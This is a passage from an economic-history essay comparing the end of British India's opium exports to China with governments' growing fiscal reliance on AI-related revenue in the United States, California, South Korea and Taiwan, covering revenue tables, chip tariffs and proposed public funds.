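In January 1913 Acland said that Britain did not intend to help the importers by ending the agreement under Article 7, but that India had taken steps to suspend sales of certified opium (Hansard 1913). In February the government announced that Calcutta would sell no more opium for China after 1 April until further notice. It also cut that year's sales for other countries from 13,200 chests to 9,000, and said in Hansard that merchants could make up any shortage by sending those countries some of their unsold stock.

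On 7 May Montagu told the Commons that India was prepared to send no more opium to China, even after the merchants had sold their stocks, on the sole condition that China remained determined to get rid of its own poppy. India gave up the right to send China up to 37,000 more chests between 1913 and 1916. The agreement remained in force, so merchants could go on selling their stocks in provinces that had not closed. China closed the whole country to Indian opium in 1917.

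The official reason for the early end was China's campaign, but China had not supplied the proof of complete suppression that the agreement required. The more immediate cause was the unsold opium. Further sales by India would have added to a stock that was already threatening banks in Shanghai, and merchants would have had less reason to bid at Calcutta. The men who most wanted to keep trading with China had asked for a pause in sales.

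### What held and what nearly broke

India's side of the agreement held because it was simple. The Government of India had to cut sales by the same 5,100 chests every year, and it controlled both the Calcutta auctions and the permits at Bombay. It did not have to persuade more than a million growers to obey a ban, because it was their only lawful buyer. High prices also helped by making up for some of the lost revenue.

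The *pari passu* condition helped Britain and the Government of India accept the cuts because it let them withdraw if China was insincere. It did less to keep the cuts going. British officials waived statistical proof in 1911, and ministers overlooked a large new crop in 1912. By then, holding China to the exact terms would have meant defending a trade that the Commons had condemned and ministers had promised to end. The condition worked because Britain applied it flexibly. A government that wanted an excuse to keep the revenue could have used the same evidence to stop the cuts.

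Two weaknesses nearly broke the agreement. It protected the wholesale trade while letting China eliminate the customers, and it limited how much opium India could sell each year without accounting for unsold stock. The negotiators had seen the second problem in May 1911, when they subtracted the 21,000 old chests from future exports. They could have made the subtraction permanent, so that India issued fewer permits whenever stocks built up in the Chinese ports. This would probably have stopped the sales in 1912, before merchants had bought so many chests they could not sell.

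## What the phase-out cost and what it left behind

India stopped selling opium for China in 1913, four years before the 1907 agreement required. Officials had warned that ending the trade would drain the treasury, hurt the growers and anger the princes. Opium revenue rose before falling by more than four-fifths from its peak, and by the time it fell the government had other sources of income.

### Opium revenue after 1907

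Most of the gross figures in this table come from Dixon's India Office pamphlet and cover sales for export. The net figure for 1910-11 is a revised estimate that Montagu gave the Commons, according to Hansard's *Opium Revenue India*.

| Year | Gross revenue (£ million) | Net revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1906-07 | 5.66 | 3.75 |
| 1907-08 | – | 2.27, if net |
| 1908-09 | – | – |
| 1909-10 | at least 4.9 | – |
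| 1910-11 | 7.24 | 6.27 |
| 1911-12 | 4.90 | – |
| 1912-13 | 3.32 | – |
| 1913-14 | 1.28 | – |
| 1914-15 | 1.23 | – |
| 1915-16 | 1.50 | – |
| 1916-17 | 2.46 | – |
| 1917-18 | 2.14 | – |
| 1918-19 | 2.45 | – |
| 1919-20 | 2.39 | – |
| 1920-21 | 1.95 | – |

Newman puts opium revenue for 1907-08 at 34 million rupees in *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14*, without saying whether this is gross or net. The figure is too low for gross receipts, because the government planned to auction about 50,000 Bengal chests in 1907 and they usually fetched well over 1,000 rupees each. The minimum for 1909-10 adds a windfall of £1.1 million to the £3.8 million the government budgeted for Bengal opium.

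The figure for 1912-13 is probably too low. Sir Guy Fleetwood Wilson, Baker's successor as finance member of the Viceroy's council, expected £5.06 million from opium that year, according to the proceedings of the Council of the Governor General of India (1913). Opium sold inside India explains only part of the difference. Dixon may have left out what merchants bid for the right to export Malwa opium, in which case revenue fell even more steeply in 1913-14 than the table shows.

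### How fewer chests brought in more money

In 1906-07 the government took 84.9 million rupees from opium. If exports were close to their recent average of 67,000 chests, it received about 1,270 rupees for each one. By 1910 the ceiling on exports was 51,700 chests, 23% below that average. Yet gross revenue in 1910-11 was 28% higher than in 1906-07, at 108.6 million rupees, or about 2,100 for each chest. Net revenue grew by about two-thirds, because the government was also buying less raw opium from growers.

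These averages mix Bengal auctions with Malwa fees, and the chests and the money do not cover exactly the same months. The Calcutta auctions give a cleaner example. The government planned to sell 42,300 Bengal chests in 1909-10, an average of 3,525 a month. According to the Council of the Governor General of India (1910), the average price was 1,439 rupees in October 1909 and 2,044 in January 1910. At these prices, a month's sale brought in 5.1 million rupees in October and 7.2 million in January. In January the government could have sold 30% fewer chests and still earned as much as in October.

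India's cuts were too small to explain such a rise in price. By 1910 they had removed 15,300 chests from a Chinese market of perhaps 357,000, or about 4%. China's suppression of its own crop removed far more, and smokers who could no longer find Chinese opium competed for the Indian supply. The higher price therefore depended on China keeping its side of the agreement, which most officials in Calcutta had doubted it would do.

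Merchants also speculated. In the first half of November 1909 they paid duty in advance on 17,000 Malwa chests, hoping to secure a place in the shrinking export quota. The authorities at Indore then refused to take more money. The government kept the duty on chests that merchants could ship in 1911 and refunded the rest.

Higher prices had more than made up for the loss of a quarter of the exports, but the boom ended in late 1912, when Chinese officials were obstructing the trade and merchants in Shanghai and Hong Kong could not sell their stocks. At the auctions for Malwa opium, the price fell from 2,448 rupees a chest in August to 722 in December. For 1913-14 Wilson expected to sell only 9,000 Bengal chests, all for countries other than China, at 1,800 rupees each. With nearly all the exports lost, each of those chests would have had to sell for more than 9,400 rupees to match the revenue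 of 1906-07.

### How the government filled the gap

In February 1910 Wilson told the council that he needed new taxes because opium exports to China were shrinking and the new province of Eastern Bengal and Assam needed to keep more of its land revenue. Without these two burdens, he said, existing taxes would have covered the normal growth in spending.

A newspaper summary of his budget, *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1910), put the new taxes at £1,133,000 and the loss from opium at £871,000. Higher customs duties on liquor, tobacco, silver and petroleum were to raise £967,000, and higher stamp duties were to raise most of the rest. According to The Spectator (1910), council members from Bombay resisted the silver duty because they feared it would damage their cotton trade with China. Many people in India had suggested a tax on sugar instead.

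The four customs duties would replace only about a quarter of the net opium revenue of 1906-07, but they still placed part of the cost on Indians, as opponents of abolition had predicted. Wilson said that no right-minded man could add to India's taxes "with a light heart", since so many of its people were poor. He did not raise the salt duty, which fell most heavily on the poor.

Wilson did not need the money that year. Net opium revenue in 1910-11 was £2.7 million higher than he had budgeted, more than twice what he hoped to raise from all the new taxes. In rupees, it was even higher than in the very good year of 1880-81. Indians began paying taxes to replace the opium revenue while opium was earning more than ever. Wilson's caution was still reasonable, because the taxes would keep bringing in money after opium prices fell. A cable in the Press Association's *The Indian Estimates* of March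 1911 reported that the government already expected opium revenue to fall by £3.3 million in the coming year.

He also kept most of the windfalls out of ordinary spending. Each year the government set a standard figure in advance for what a shrinking opium trade might normally earn, and treated anything above it as a one-off gain. In 1912-13 the standard figure was £3.6 million, and Wilson expected £1.46 million more. He planned to use two-thirds of the excess to repay short-term debt in London and the rest for universities and student hostels.

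This made the loss of the China trade much easier to absorb. The estimate of opium revenue for 1913-14 was £1.45 million, which was £3.6 million less than the year before but only about £2.2 million less than the government had been treating as regular income.

Railways more than covered this difference, as good harvests and busy trade raised their net receipts by over £5 million between 1909-10 and 1912-13. Army costs did not rise either, and the original estimate for 1912-13 was the lowest since 1903-04. In March 1913 Wilson proposed no new taxes, budgeted for a surplus of about £1.3 million, and gave the provinces more money for schools and sanitation. India had given up the China trade without the bankruptcy that the *Hindu* had feared in 1895.

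The timing was fortunate. Net railway receipts had dropped by more than £2 million in 1908-09, after a famine. If China had stopped buying opium that year, Wilson's predecessor would probably have had to borrow or raise taxes sharply.

Dixon put the cost of stopping the exports at £4 million a year. That is roughly how far gross receipts had fallen since 1906-07, but it overstates the loss because the government had also stopped buying most of the raw opium. The true cost was probably closer to £3 million a year, less than 4% of India's gross revenue in 1913-14.

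### Growers, princes and merchants

The Bengal agencies had 613,996 acres under poppy in 1905-06 and 144,561 in 1913-14. If plots were still as small as in 1879-80, more than a million growers had farmed the land taken out of poppy. At the old yield of 16 pounds an acre and a price of about five rupees a seer, opium from that land would have earned them about 18 million rupees a year. They could plant other crops, so their actual loss was smaller, and Bauer's figures suggest that many should have been better off without poppy.

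Conditions favoured a switch from poppy to other crops. Hansard's *East India Revenue Accounts Indian Budget* records that the Commons heard in July 1910 that Indian farmers had gained greatly from higher prices while their land tax had stayed the same. In the United Provinces, where the Benares agency bought its opium, the wheat harvest of 1912 was better than the record crop of 1911. Average opium yields in Bengal later fell to 12 pounds an acre because poppy was disappearing from the more fertile land, which suggests that growers with good fields had found better uses for them.

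Unlike opium, wheat did not come with an interest-free advance from the government. Dixon says that cultivators could also get loans for other crops, but does not give the terms or the number of people who received them. A landless tenant who had depended on the opium advance to pay his rent may have had to borrow from a moneylender instead. The acreage figures do not show how often this happened.

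The princely states suffered a clearer loss. They grew poppies on about 400,000 acres in the late nineteenth century. After the China trade closed, the area was between 10,000 and 57,000 acres in the years for which Dixon gives figures. Chinese competition had already caused some of the decline. When the trade ended, the states still had 60,000 chests of unsold opium, enough to supply all legal consumption in British India for nearly eight years.

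The Government of India had no formal duty to help the states, but it bought opium from them for its own licensed shops. By 1918-19 it had bought the equivalent of about three-quarters of the unsold stock. Wilson budgeted £560,000 for these purchases in 1913-14, or 1,200 rupees for each of the 7,001 chests bought that year. This was a good price by the standards of 1888-89, when a trader had only 673 rupees left from a Malwa chest after paying the pass fee. The purchases also kept the opium away from smugglers. But the states had lost their export income for good, and Dixon, who was defending the government, admitted that they had "never been completely reconciled" to the policy.

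No reliable total exists for the merchants' losses. For years they had asked the government in Calcutta to suspend its sales, and Wilson had refused because a pause would have given a monopoly to whoever already held opium. After prices collapsed, he met the merchants in Bombay and accepted that they were in real trouble. He could not change the sales programme without three months' notice, so the government set a minimum price high enough to stop sales for China at once.

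The older opium families had other businesses by then. Gardner and Roy (2020) note in *The Economic History of Colonialism* that opium profits had gone into Indian cotton mills and Malayan tin mines. These investments would not have helped a smaller trader who had borrowed against chests he could no longer sell.

Dixon's account of the princely states does not mention the unrest that officials had feared, but it appeared in an India Office pamphlet, and the India Office had little reason to publicize unrest. Ending the China trade was also a poor test of that fear, because it did not require any Indian user to give up opium.

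### The return of the Chinese poppy

Temple had predicted that if India stopped exporting opium, China would grow more. Instead, both supplies fell together for the first few years. Dixon describes Chinese officials suppressing the crop throughout 1913, often with great violence. Nobody measured how much of the crop was left when China closed the whole country to Indian opium in 1917, but in October 1918 the Commons heard that there was no official information of any increase since then.

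By then the increase had already begun. In 1918 farmers in five provinces were planting considerable amounts of poppy. China was sliding into civil war, and the warlords who controlled much of the country needed money for their troops, so they allowed farmers to grow poppy and taxed the crop. In June 1919 a British traveller reported poppy in 30 to 50% of the fields along his route through Szechuan. Dixon cites consuls, missionaries and the Shanghai Chamber of Commerce as evidence that China was again the world's largest producer of opium.

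Prices support these reports. By 1920 opium generally cost half as much as in 1918, although the warlords taxed it heavily. In Yunnan it sold for 30 cents an ounce, less than it cost to produce in India.

Dixon concluded that Britain's sacrifice had "entirely failed to benefit China". He compared depriving the Chinese of Bengal opium to banning champagne without affecting gin. He was right that the phase-out did not end opium smoking in China, but "entirely" is too strong, since China had much less opium for several years.

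The revival also gives only weak support to Temple's argument that Chinese farmers would fill the gap India left. Much of the new crop was in Szechuan, Shensi, Yunnan and Kansu. Vice-Consul Spence had reported in 1882 that people in all four provinces hardly ever used Indian opium, so the new poppy there was not replacing it. The harvests returned about five years after India's last sales for China, by which time the central government had lost control. If India had kept exporting, the warlords would still have needed to pay their soldiers. Indian merchants would have had to compete with large amounts of cheap Chinese opium, so India would probably have lost much of the revenue anyway.

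Smokers could also turn to other drugs. Britain agreed to attend an international opium conference at The Hague in December 1911 only if it also dealt with morphia and cocaine. According to the British Delegates to the International Opium Conference (1912), ministers were worried that both habits were spreading in India and China. Adamson had warned of this after his years in Burma, though it does not prove that people took up morphia because they could not get opium.

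### The customers who remained

The 1911 agreement covered only China, and India went on selling opium to the rest of Asia. In 1911 the government limited these exports to 14,000 chests a year, below the 16,000 that the original plan had allowed, and it lowered the limit again in the next two years. It wanted to stop merchants from smuggling the opium into China, where prices were much higher.

From 1915 the Government of India sold most of the opium directly to other governments. Hong Kong, the Straits Settlements, British North Borneo, Ceylon, the Dutch East Indies and Siam signed agreements. Siam took 1,700 chests a year between 1918 and 1920. Japan had no agreement and bought at the Calcutta auctions, taking 1,936 chests in 1918-19. By 1921 the auctions had almost ended, with 705 chests sold.

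Dixon presented direct sales as a safeguard, because each buying government became publicly responsible for importing no more than its territory's "legitimate requirements". The arrangement made smuggling harder. But several of the governments deciding how much opium their people needed also depended on income from selling it to smokers. The Straits Settlements had often raised about half their revenue that way.

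India's export revenue doubled between 1914-15 and 1916-17, mostly because prices rose. During the First World War India also sent Britain more than 10,000 chests of medical opium, which are not in the ordinary export figures. In 1916-17 gross revenue from exports was still 43% of what opium had brought in ten years earlier. Dixon cited the fall in revenue after 1913 as proof that money did not influence Indian opium policy. The fall proves that the government was willing to give up the Chinese market, but the government was still earning about £2 million a year from its other customers.

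Other producers gave India a reason to keep supplying the colonies. At The Hague, French and Portuguese delegates warned that countries outside the agreement might profit from the restraint of those inside it. The conference decided to invite the absent powers of Europe and America to sign before the treaty took effect. Turkey, a major producer, refused. Persia signed but did not accept the article against exporting opium to countries that banned it. Either could have supplied the colonies if India had stopped. This risk was more immediate than it had been in China, where most of the opium was home-grown.

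In 1926 the Government of India decided to end exports for non-medical use as well, again by cutting them by a tenth each year. The last shipments were in 1935, more than twenty years after the China trade ended. Opium production never stopped, and as Allen points out in Engelsberg Ideas, the Indian government still produces the drug.

### Whether Indians replaced the Chinese customers

Some scholars argue that the government made up for the loss of the China trade by selling more opium to Indians. Winther says the Royal Commission's verdict on opium eating condoned a dramatic increase in poppy growing and in opium production for use in India. M. Emdad-ul Haq, a political scientist, argues that to replace its lost export revenue, the government abandoned its old policy of keeping Indian consumption low.

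The strongest evidence for this view is that the government's factories increased their output of excise opium by about half, from 5,635 chests in 1905-06 to 8,512 in 1918-19. But factory output is a poor measure of consumption, because Indians also used opium from Malwa and from licensed growers in the Punjab.

The consumption figures do not support the claim. People in British India bought 8,334 chests through legal channels in 1911-12 and 7,480 in 1919-20, about 10% less. Consumption per head was 27 grains when the Royal Commission took evidence and 26 in 1920. The number of licensed shops fell from 8,136 in 1907-08 to 6,394 in the early 1920s. These figures leave out smuggled opium, which may have increased as the legal price rose but earned the government nothing.

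The government made more money from each Indian customer. Excise revenue from opium rose from £1.01 million in 1911-12 to £1.68 million in 1919-20, even though people were buying less. Wholesale prices rose everywhere, from about 20 rupees a seer to 55 in the United Provinces. Some of this was wartime inflation. The extra £670,000 a year was about a sixth of what Dixon said the China trade had been worth. It went to the provinces, while the central government had borne the loss of the exports.

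Winther and Haq are right that sales to Indians became a larger share of the remaining opium revenue. But the government collected that money from roughly the same amount of opium as before, and these sales did not replace the Chinese market. Total poppy growing fell by about three-quarters, which is hard to reconcile with a dramatic increase in poppy growing for the Indian market.

Gibbon doubts that revenue was the main reason for keeping the Indian shops open. He thinks officials were defending a system of regulation that they believed suited Indian habits and kept the country quiet. He quotes a letter by J. B. Wingate, an official in Rangoon who in 1910 opposed both a wider ban on opium and a higher price. Wingate feared that a higher price would encourage smuggling, and he did not mention revenue. One letter cannot establish what motivated a whole government, but higher prices and fewer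 shops look more like the old policy of "maximum revenue from minimum consumption" than a campaign to find new customers.

### The poppy districts a century later

The system may have caused harm in the growing districts that lasted long after the trade ended. In *An opium curse?* (2019), Lehne, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, studied whether places that once grew opium for the British are worse off today.

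Lehne compared land on either side of the administrative boundaries of the opium-growing area, because poppy districts differed from the rest of India in many other ways that would make a simple comparison misleading. Some land on both sides had soil and climate well suited to poppy, but growers could lawfully plant it on only one side. Suitable land should do badly today on both sides if poor soil or some other natural feature explains the poverty, but only where the government allowed the crop if the opium system was responsible.

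Lehne found that places better suited to poppy now have lower literacy and fewer public services if they lie inside the opium districts, but not if they lie just across the boundary. He repeated the test with other crops and found no similar difference at the boundary, which makes it less likely that he was measuring the effect of good farmland.

Colonial records suggest a reason. Districts that grew more poppy had fewer schools and more police, and the British administration spent less per person there on health and education. Lehne concludes that officials in these districts concentrated on running and policing the opium monopoly and invested less in the rest of the local economy.

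The method is much stronger than comparing district averages, but it cannot separate the harm done under the monopoly from any harm done when the government withdrew. Losing the crop could also have made these places poorer and left them with lower literacy today. The colonial spending records support the first explanation, because they link poppy growing itself to fewer schools and less spending on health. If so, ending the trade neither caused the damage nor repaired it. The Government of India bought up the princes' unsold opium, but the districts that had grown the government's own supply for more than a century still needed schools.

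## How much public money now comes from AI

Unlike the Government of India, which recorded its opium revenue under a separate heading in its annual accounts, governments today do not record revenue from AI separately. The money reaches them through a charge on chips sold to China, through ordinary taxes on profits, pay and share dealing, and through shares they own in technology companies. In late 2026 the ordinary taxes bring in far more than the other two sources.

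### The American charge on chips for China

Nvidia and AMD are American companies that design processors for training and running AI systems. In 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced of these processors to China. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let both companies sell certain chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*, President Trump raised the rate to 25% when he approved sales of Nvidia's H200 that December.

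The legal basis for such a bargain was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration turned the charge into an import tariff. Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*, explains that the duty applies when the chips enter the United States and their owner then sends them abroad. The government relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, but the export rules require independent testing in the United States, so chips for China pass through American customs. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

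In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first limited deliveries in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

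Sales then picked up briefly. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and left them out of its sales forecast. It gave no reason, but the Chinese government had been restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors.

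No official figure for the tariff's revenue appears to be public. If Nvidia paid 25% on the full $2.4 billion, the government received about $600 million. It may have received more, because about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. HotHardware cites an estimate that values 1.5 million H200s at $23 billion, or about $15,000 each. At that price the waiting chips were worth about $9 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. If all of them had gone through American customs and been taxed at 25%, the tariff would have raised about $2.3 billion.

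Even the higher figure is less than 0.05% of federal revenue, which exceeds $5 trillion a year. The charge attracted attention because the government was taking a cut of sales it had recently banned, but the federal budget does not depend on the money.

### California's income tax

California's largest source of revenue is its personal income tax. Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, which the state taxes like wages, and investors owe tax when they sell shares at a profit. The top 1% of earners pay nearly half of the tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock gains boost California revenue by $11 billion* (2025). Receipts therefore rise and fall with the stock market.

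The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, has measured part of this income. Its analyst Chas Alamo estimated that share pay at a dozen large technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, Apple and Meta, accounted for about 10% of all income tax withholding in 2025, up from more than 6% three years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026).

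This is about 5% of the state's revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* reports that withholding in October 2026 was $1.3 billion, or 15%, above the budget estimate, so the month's total was about $10 billion. A year at that rate would bring in $120 billion, and a tenth of that is $12 billion. The General Fund, the state's main account, was to receive $227.4 billion in 2026-27 under the governor's January proposal, according to *California*, a page by the National Association of State Budget Officers.

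This estimate could be too high or too low. It includes people at Apple and PayPal whose shares would have had some value without AI, but it leaves out investors' gains and the employees of companies outside Alamo's group, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

California would probably lose much more than 5% of its revenue if the boom ended in a crash. In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published on 18 November, the Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the stock market appeared to be in a speculative bubble. It forecast a deficit of $2 billion in 2027-28 and much larger ones later. If the market crashed during 2027, it said, deficits would exceed $30 billion a year and the state's reserves would not cover them. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) puts the 2028-29 deficit at $15 billion without an abrupt crash and $35 billion with one.

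The lost revenue would exceed the $20 billion difference between those deficits, because California's constitution ties some spending, mainly on schools, to revenue. In May 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that each extra dollar of revenue raised required spending by about 50 cents. If the rule works the same way in reverse, a $20 billion increase in the deficit implies a revenue loss of about $40 billion, or roughly a sixth of the General Fund. That is close to opium's share of Indian revenue in the 1880s. But a crash would also reduce the value of shares that have little to do with AI.

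California has already committed much of the extra money. CalMatters reports that the budget Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June 2026 depended largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay major cuts to health services, especially for undocumented immigrants. In January, while tax receipts were soaring, he had proposed using $10 billion of reserves and nearly $6 billion of new borrowing. The Legislative Analyst's Office advised against both and told legislators to prepare for revenue to be tens of billions of dollars lower within one or two years.

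A budget is also slow to change. Ann Hollingshead of California's Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026) that markets can fall within hours or days, while the state plans its spending about 18 months ahead. Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, compared closing a $15 billion gap to cancelling every voluntary expansion of services since 2019 outside education, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026).

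The state's Department of Finance replied that revenue was still surging and that voters had just allowed the state to save more. Proposition 2, passed in November, doubled the limit on the main reserve to 20% of general tax revenue. The analysts had been warning of an overheated market for a year, while collections repeatedly beat forecasts. Their warnings therefore don't reliably indicate when a crash might come, but they do show how little California has saved for one.

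### South Korea's chip taxes

South Korea earns much more from AI, relative to its size, than California does. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are two of the world's largest makers of memory chips, which AI data centres need in large quantities. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) gives the two companies' combined operating profit for 2025 as 91 trillion won. Financial markets expected it to reach 638 trillion won in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom* (2026).

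At the end of September South Korea's finance ministry raised its estimate of national tax revenue for 2026 to 478.6 trillion won (about $354 billion). That was 28% more than in 2025 and 88.4 trillion won above the original budget. The ministry expected 136.4 trillion won from corporate tax, up from 84.6 trillion the year before. Bonuses at chipmakers were raising income tax receipts, and heavy share trading had more than doubled the expected revenue from the securities transaction tax.

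Most of the extra corporate tax had not arrived when the government last published its collections. *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) reports that receipts from January to July were only 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier. Companies make an interim payment in August, based on their first-half profits. Analysts at KB Securities, a Korean investment bank, estimated that Samsung and SK hynix would pay about 50 trillion won or more, according to *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (The Korea Times, 2026). This fits well with the ministry's later estimate, which implies that corporate tax from August to December would be about 47 trillion won higher than in the same months of 2025.

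This revenue is very unstable. National tax revenue fell short of the forecast by 56.4 trillion won in 2023 and by 30.8 trillion in 2024. For 2027 the ministry expects 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax, more than two and a half times the 2025 total and more than it expects from income tax. Park (2026) reports in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* that this surge has revived calls for new rules to limit swings in the budget.

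### Taiwan's profits and share trading

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, but its tax figures are harder to interpret. Its companies paid a record NT$1.148 trillion in corporate income tax in 2025, according to UDN's *AI 紅利發威！營所稅今年可望連5年破兆再創新高*, a report on finance ministry statistics. That was 31% of all tax revenue. But the figure covers every company in Taiwan, and the ministry says that corporate tax has long provided 20 to 30% of the total. The increase over the usual level is a better sign of what AI has added, though good years in other industries also contributed.

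The boom in AI shares has had a quicker effect on Taiwan's tax on share sales. *Tax revenue soars, driven by surge in stock transactions* (Hsu, 2026) reports that this tax brought in NT$178.3 billion in the first four months of 2026, or 21% of the NT$845 billion the government collected. That percentage is misleadingly high because companies pay much of their income tax later in the year. If revenue continued at the same pace, the tax would raise about NT$535 billion in 2026, equal to 14% of all the tax Taiwan collected in 2025. It applies to sales of all shares, not only those of AI suppliers.

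Taiwan's tax revenue fell short of its target in 2025 despite income from AI. In *Tax revenue falls short of target for 1st time in 5 years*, Hsu (2026) reports that total tax revenue fell by 0.3%, even though taxes on share trading and on personal and corporate income brought in record sums. The revenue lost to weak property and car sales was greater than the gains from these taxes.

### The Korean share on the same basis as opium

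Richards's figure of 16% for opium is based on receipts before costs. The nearest Korean equivalent is the corporate tax paid by the two chipmakers. Their interim payment was estimated at 50 trillion won, about 10% of the 478.6 trillion won of national tax expected in 2026.

That denominator is too small for a fair comparison because it leaves out fees, social insurance contributions and other income. The Korea Times puts the chipmakers' first-half profit of 245 trillion won at about a third of the annual government budget, which implies a budget of about 735 trillion won. The interim payment was about 7% of that budget, close to opium's 7.5% share of Indian revenue in 1906-07.

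The share is much higher if it is based on 2026 profits rather than the tax paid that year. The estimated 50 trillion won in tax was about 20% of first-half profit. At the same rate, the profit expected for the whole year would produce about 130 trillion won in tax, much of it due in 2027. This would be 18% of the 735 trillion won budget, slightly more than the share opium provided in the 1880s.

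Such a large sum is plausible, since the government expects corporate tax from all companies to be 132 trillion won higher in 2027 than in 2025, largely because of these two. But the 18% depends on profits the companies have not finished earning, and subsidiaries abroad may pay some of the tax to other governments. It also counts all the tax on their profits, including profits from phones, household appliances and the many chips that do not go into AI systems.

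| Receipts | Amount | Share of public revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Indian opium, 1880s, yearly average | 93.5 million rupees | 16%, or about 13% on a larger total |
| Indian opium, 1906-07 | 84.9 million rupees | 7.5% |
| Korean chipmakers' interim tax, 2026 | about 50 trillion won | 10% of national taxes, or 7% of the budget |
| Korean chipmakers' tax on all profits of 2026, projected | about 130 trillion won | 27% of 2026 national taxes, or 18% of the budget |
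| Taiwan's tax on share sales, 2026, at the pace of January to April | about NT$535 billion | 14% of 2025 taxes |
| California's tax on share pay at a dozen technology companies | about $12 billion a year | 5% of the General Fund |
| US tariff on Nvidia chips for China, to October 2026 | $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion | less than 0.05% |

Opium provided more than a tenth of Indian revenue for decades. South Korea may get a similar share from its chipmakers for only a year or two, since their profits were a seventh as large in 2025. A Korean finance minister has good reason to treat most of this money as temporary, whereas officials in Calcutta could reasonably plan on some opium revenue every year.

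### Shares that governments own

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. Intel had suspended its dividend the year before, so the shares provided no regular income. If the share price rises, the stake is worth more, but the government has no more money to spend until it sells shares.

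Oil states around the Persian Gulf have invested directly in AI developers. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, bought a stake in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought one in Anthropic in 2025. These investments should be counted separately from taxes, because a fund may wait many years to sell and its government may never use the proceeds for public services.

A shareholding can still give a government a large interest in a company's success. A profit tax depends on each year's earnings, but a share's price reflects what investors expect the company to earn far into the future. A government that owns shares in an AI company could therefore lose a great deal from a new restriction long before tax receipts fell.

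### Proposals for public funds

South Korea's government wants to put part of its chip windfall into a Future Fund, which it plans to launch in 2027, and has sent a bill to the National Assembly. The Korea Times reports that more than 200 trillion won could be available, made up of 162.3 trillion won of revenue above the long-term trend and 56.2 trillion won above the official forecast. The fund would invest in new industries and pay for policies to help younger people.

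The fund would make the ordinary budget less dependent on chips, much as Fleetwood Wilson kept most of India's opium windfalls out of regular spending in 1912. Some dependence would remain, because the extra revenue also lets the government spend more and borrow less, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's tax windfall gives Seoul new room to spend* (2026).

Other proposals would take money or shares from AI companies more directly. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large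 profits.

Neither plan has raised any public revenue. Altman's would create a much broader dependence than any of the taxes above, because voters as well as finance ministries would receive money tied to the value of the largest companies.

### Growth, investment and jobs

The money governments hope AI will bring is much harder to count than the money they have received, and in the United States it is also much larger. Jacobs reports that Nvidia pledged to spend $500 billion over four years on expanding US manufacturing and design, and that TSMC planned to invest more than $165 billion in Arizona. These are promises of private spending, some of which might have happened anyway, and the government would receive only the taxes on the resulting wages and profits. But even a tenth of Nvidia's pledge would be more than twenty times the highest estimate of what the chip tariff has raised.

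The design of the tariff suggests that the administration values the AI industry more than the revenue. It could have taxed every H200 that entered the country, but it exempted those for American data centres and gave up the revenue. When Kessler defended the sales to China in January, he said they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". An official who thinks this way may be reluctant to restrict AI more because he hopes to build an industry than because he collects the duty.

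South Korea's government raised its economic growth forecast for 2026 from 2% to 3%, partly because of strong chip exports. A fall in chip sales would therefore reduce the tax it expects to collect on wages and shopping as well as on Samsung's profits.

The Los Angeles Times reports that the San Francisco Bay Area lost technology jobs between September 2024 and August 2025, while the state collected more tax from a small number of well-paid employees. "Right now, on net, AI is not a job-gainer", said Jeff Bellisario, who runs a research institute there. A state can become more dependent on taxes from AI even as fewer of its residents work in the industry.

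## Which parts of the opium case carry over to AI

Most governments could still do without their revenue from AI, but several writers expect them to become dependent on it. The argument drawn from the opium case is that once governments depend on this money, they will be slow to restrict AI even after they recognise the harm, so they must set limits before then.

### The case for expecting dependence

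Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could turn ordinary countries into something like oil states. A rentier state, such as one that depends on oil, lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxes on its people. It earns nothing extra by building better schools, so it often neglects them, a pattern known as the resource curse. If AI could do most jobs, governments would tax the companies that owned it, and most people would no longer produce anything worth taxing.

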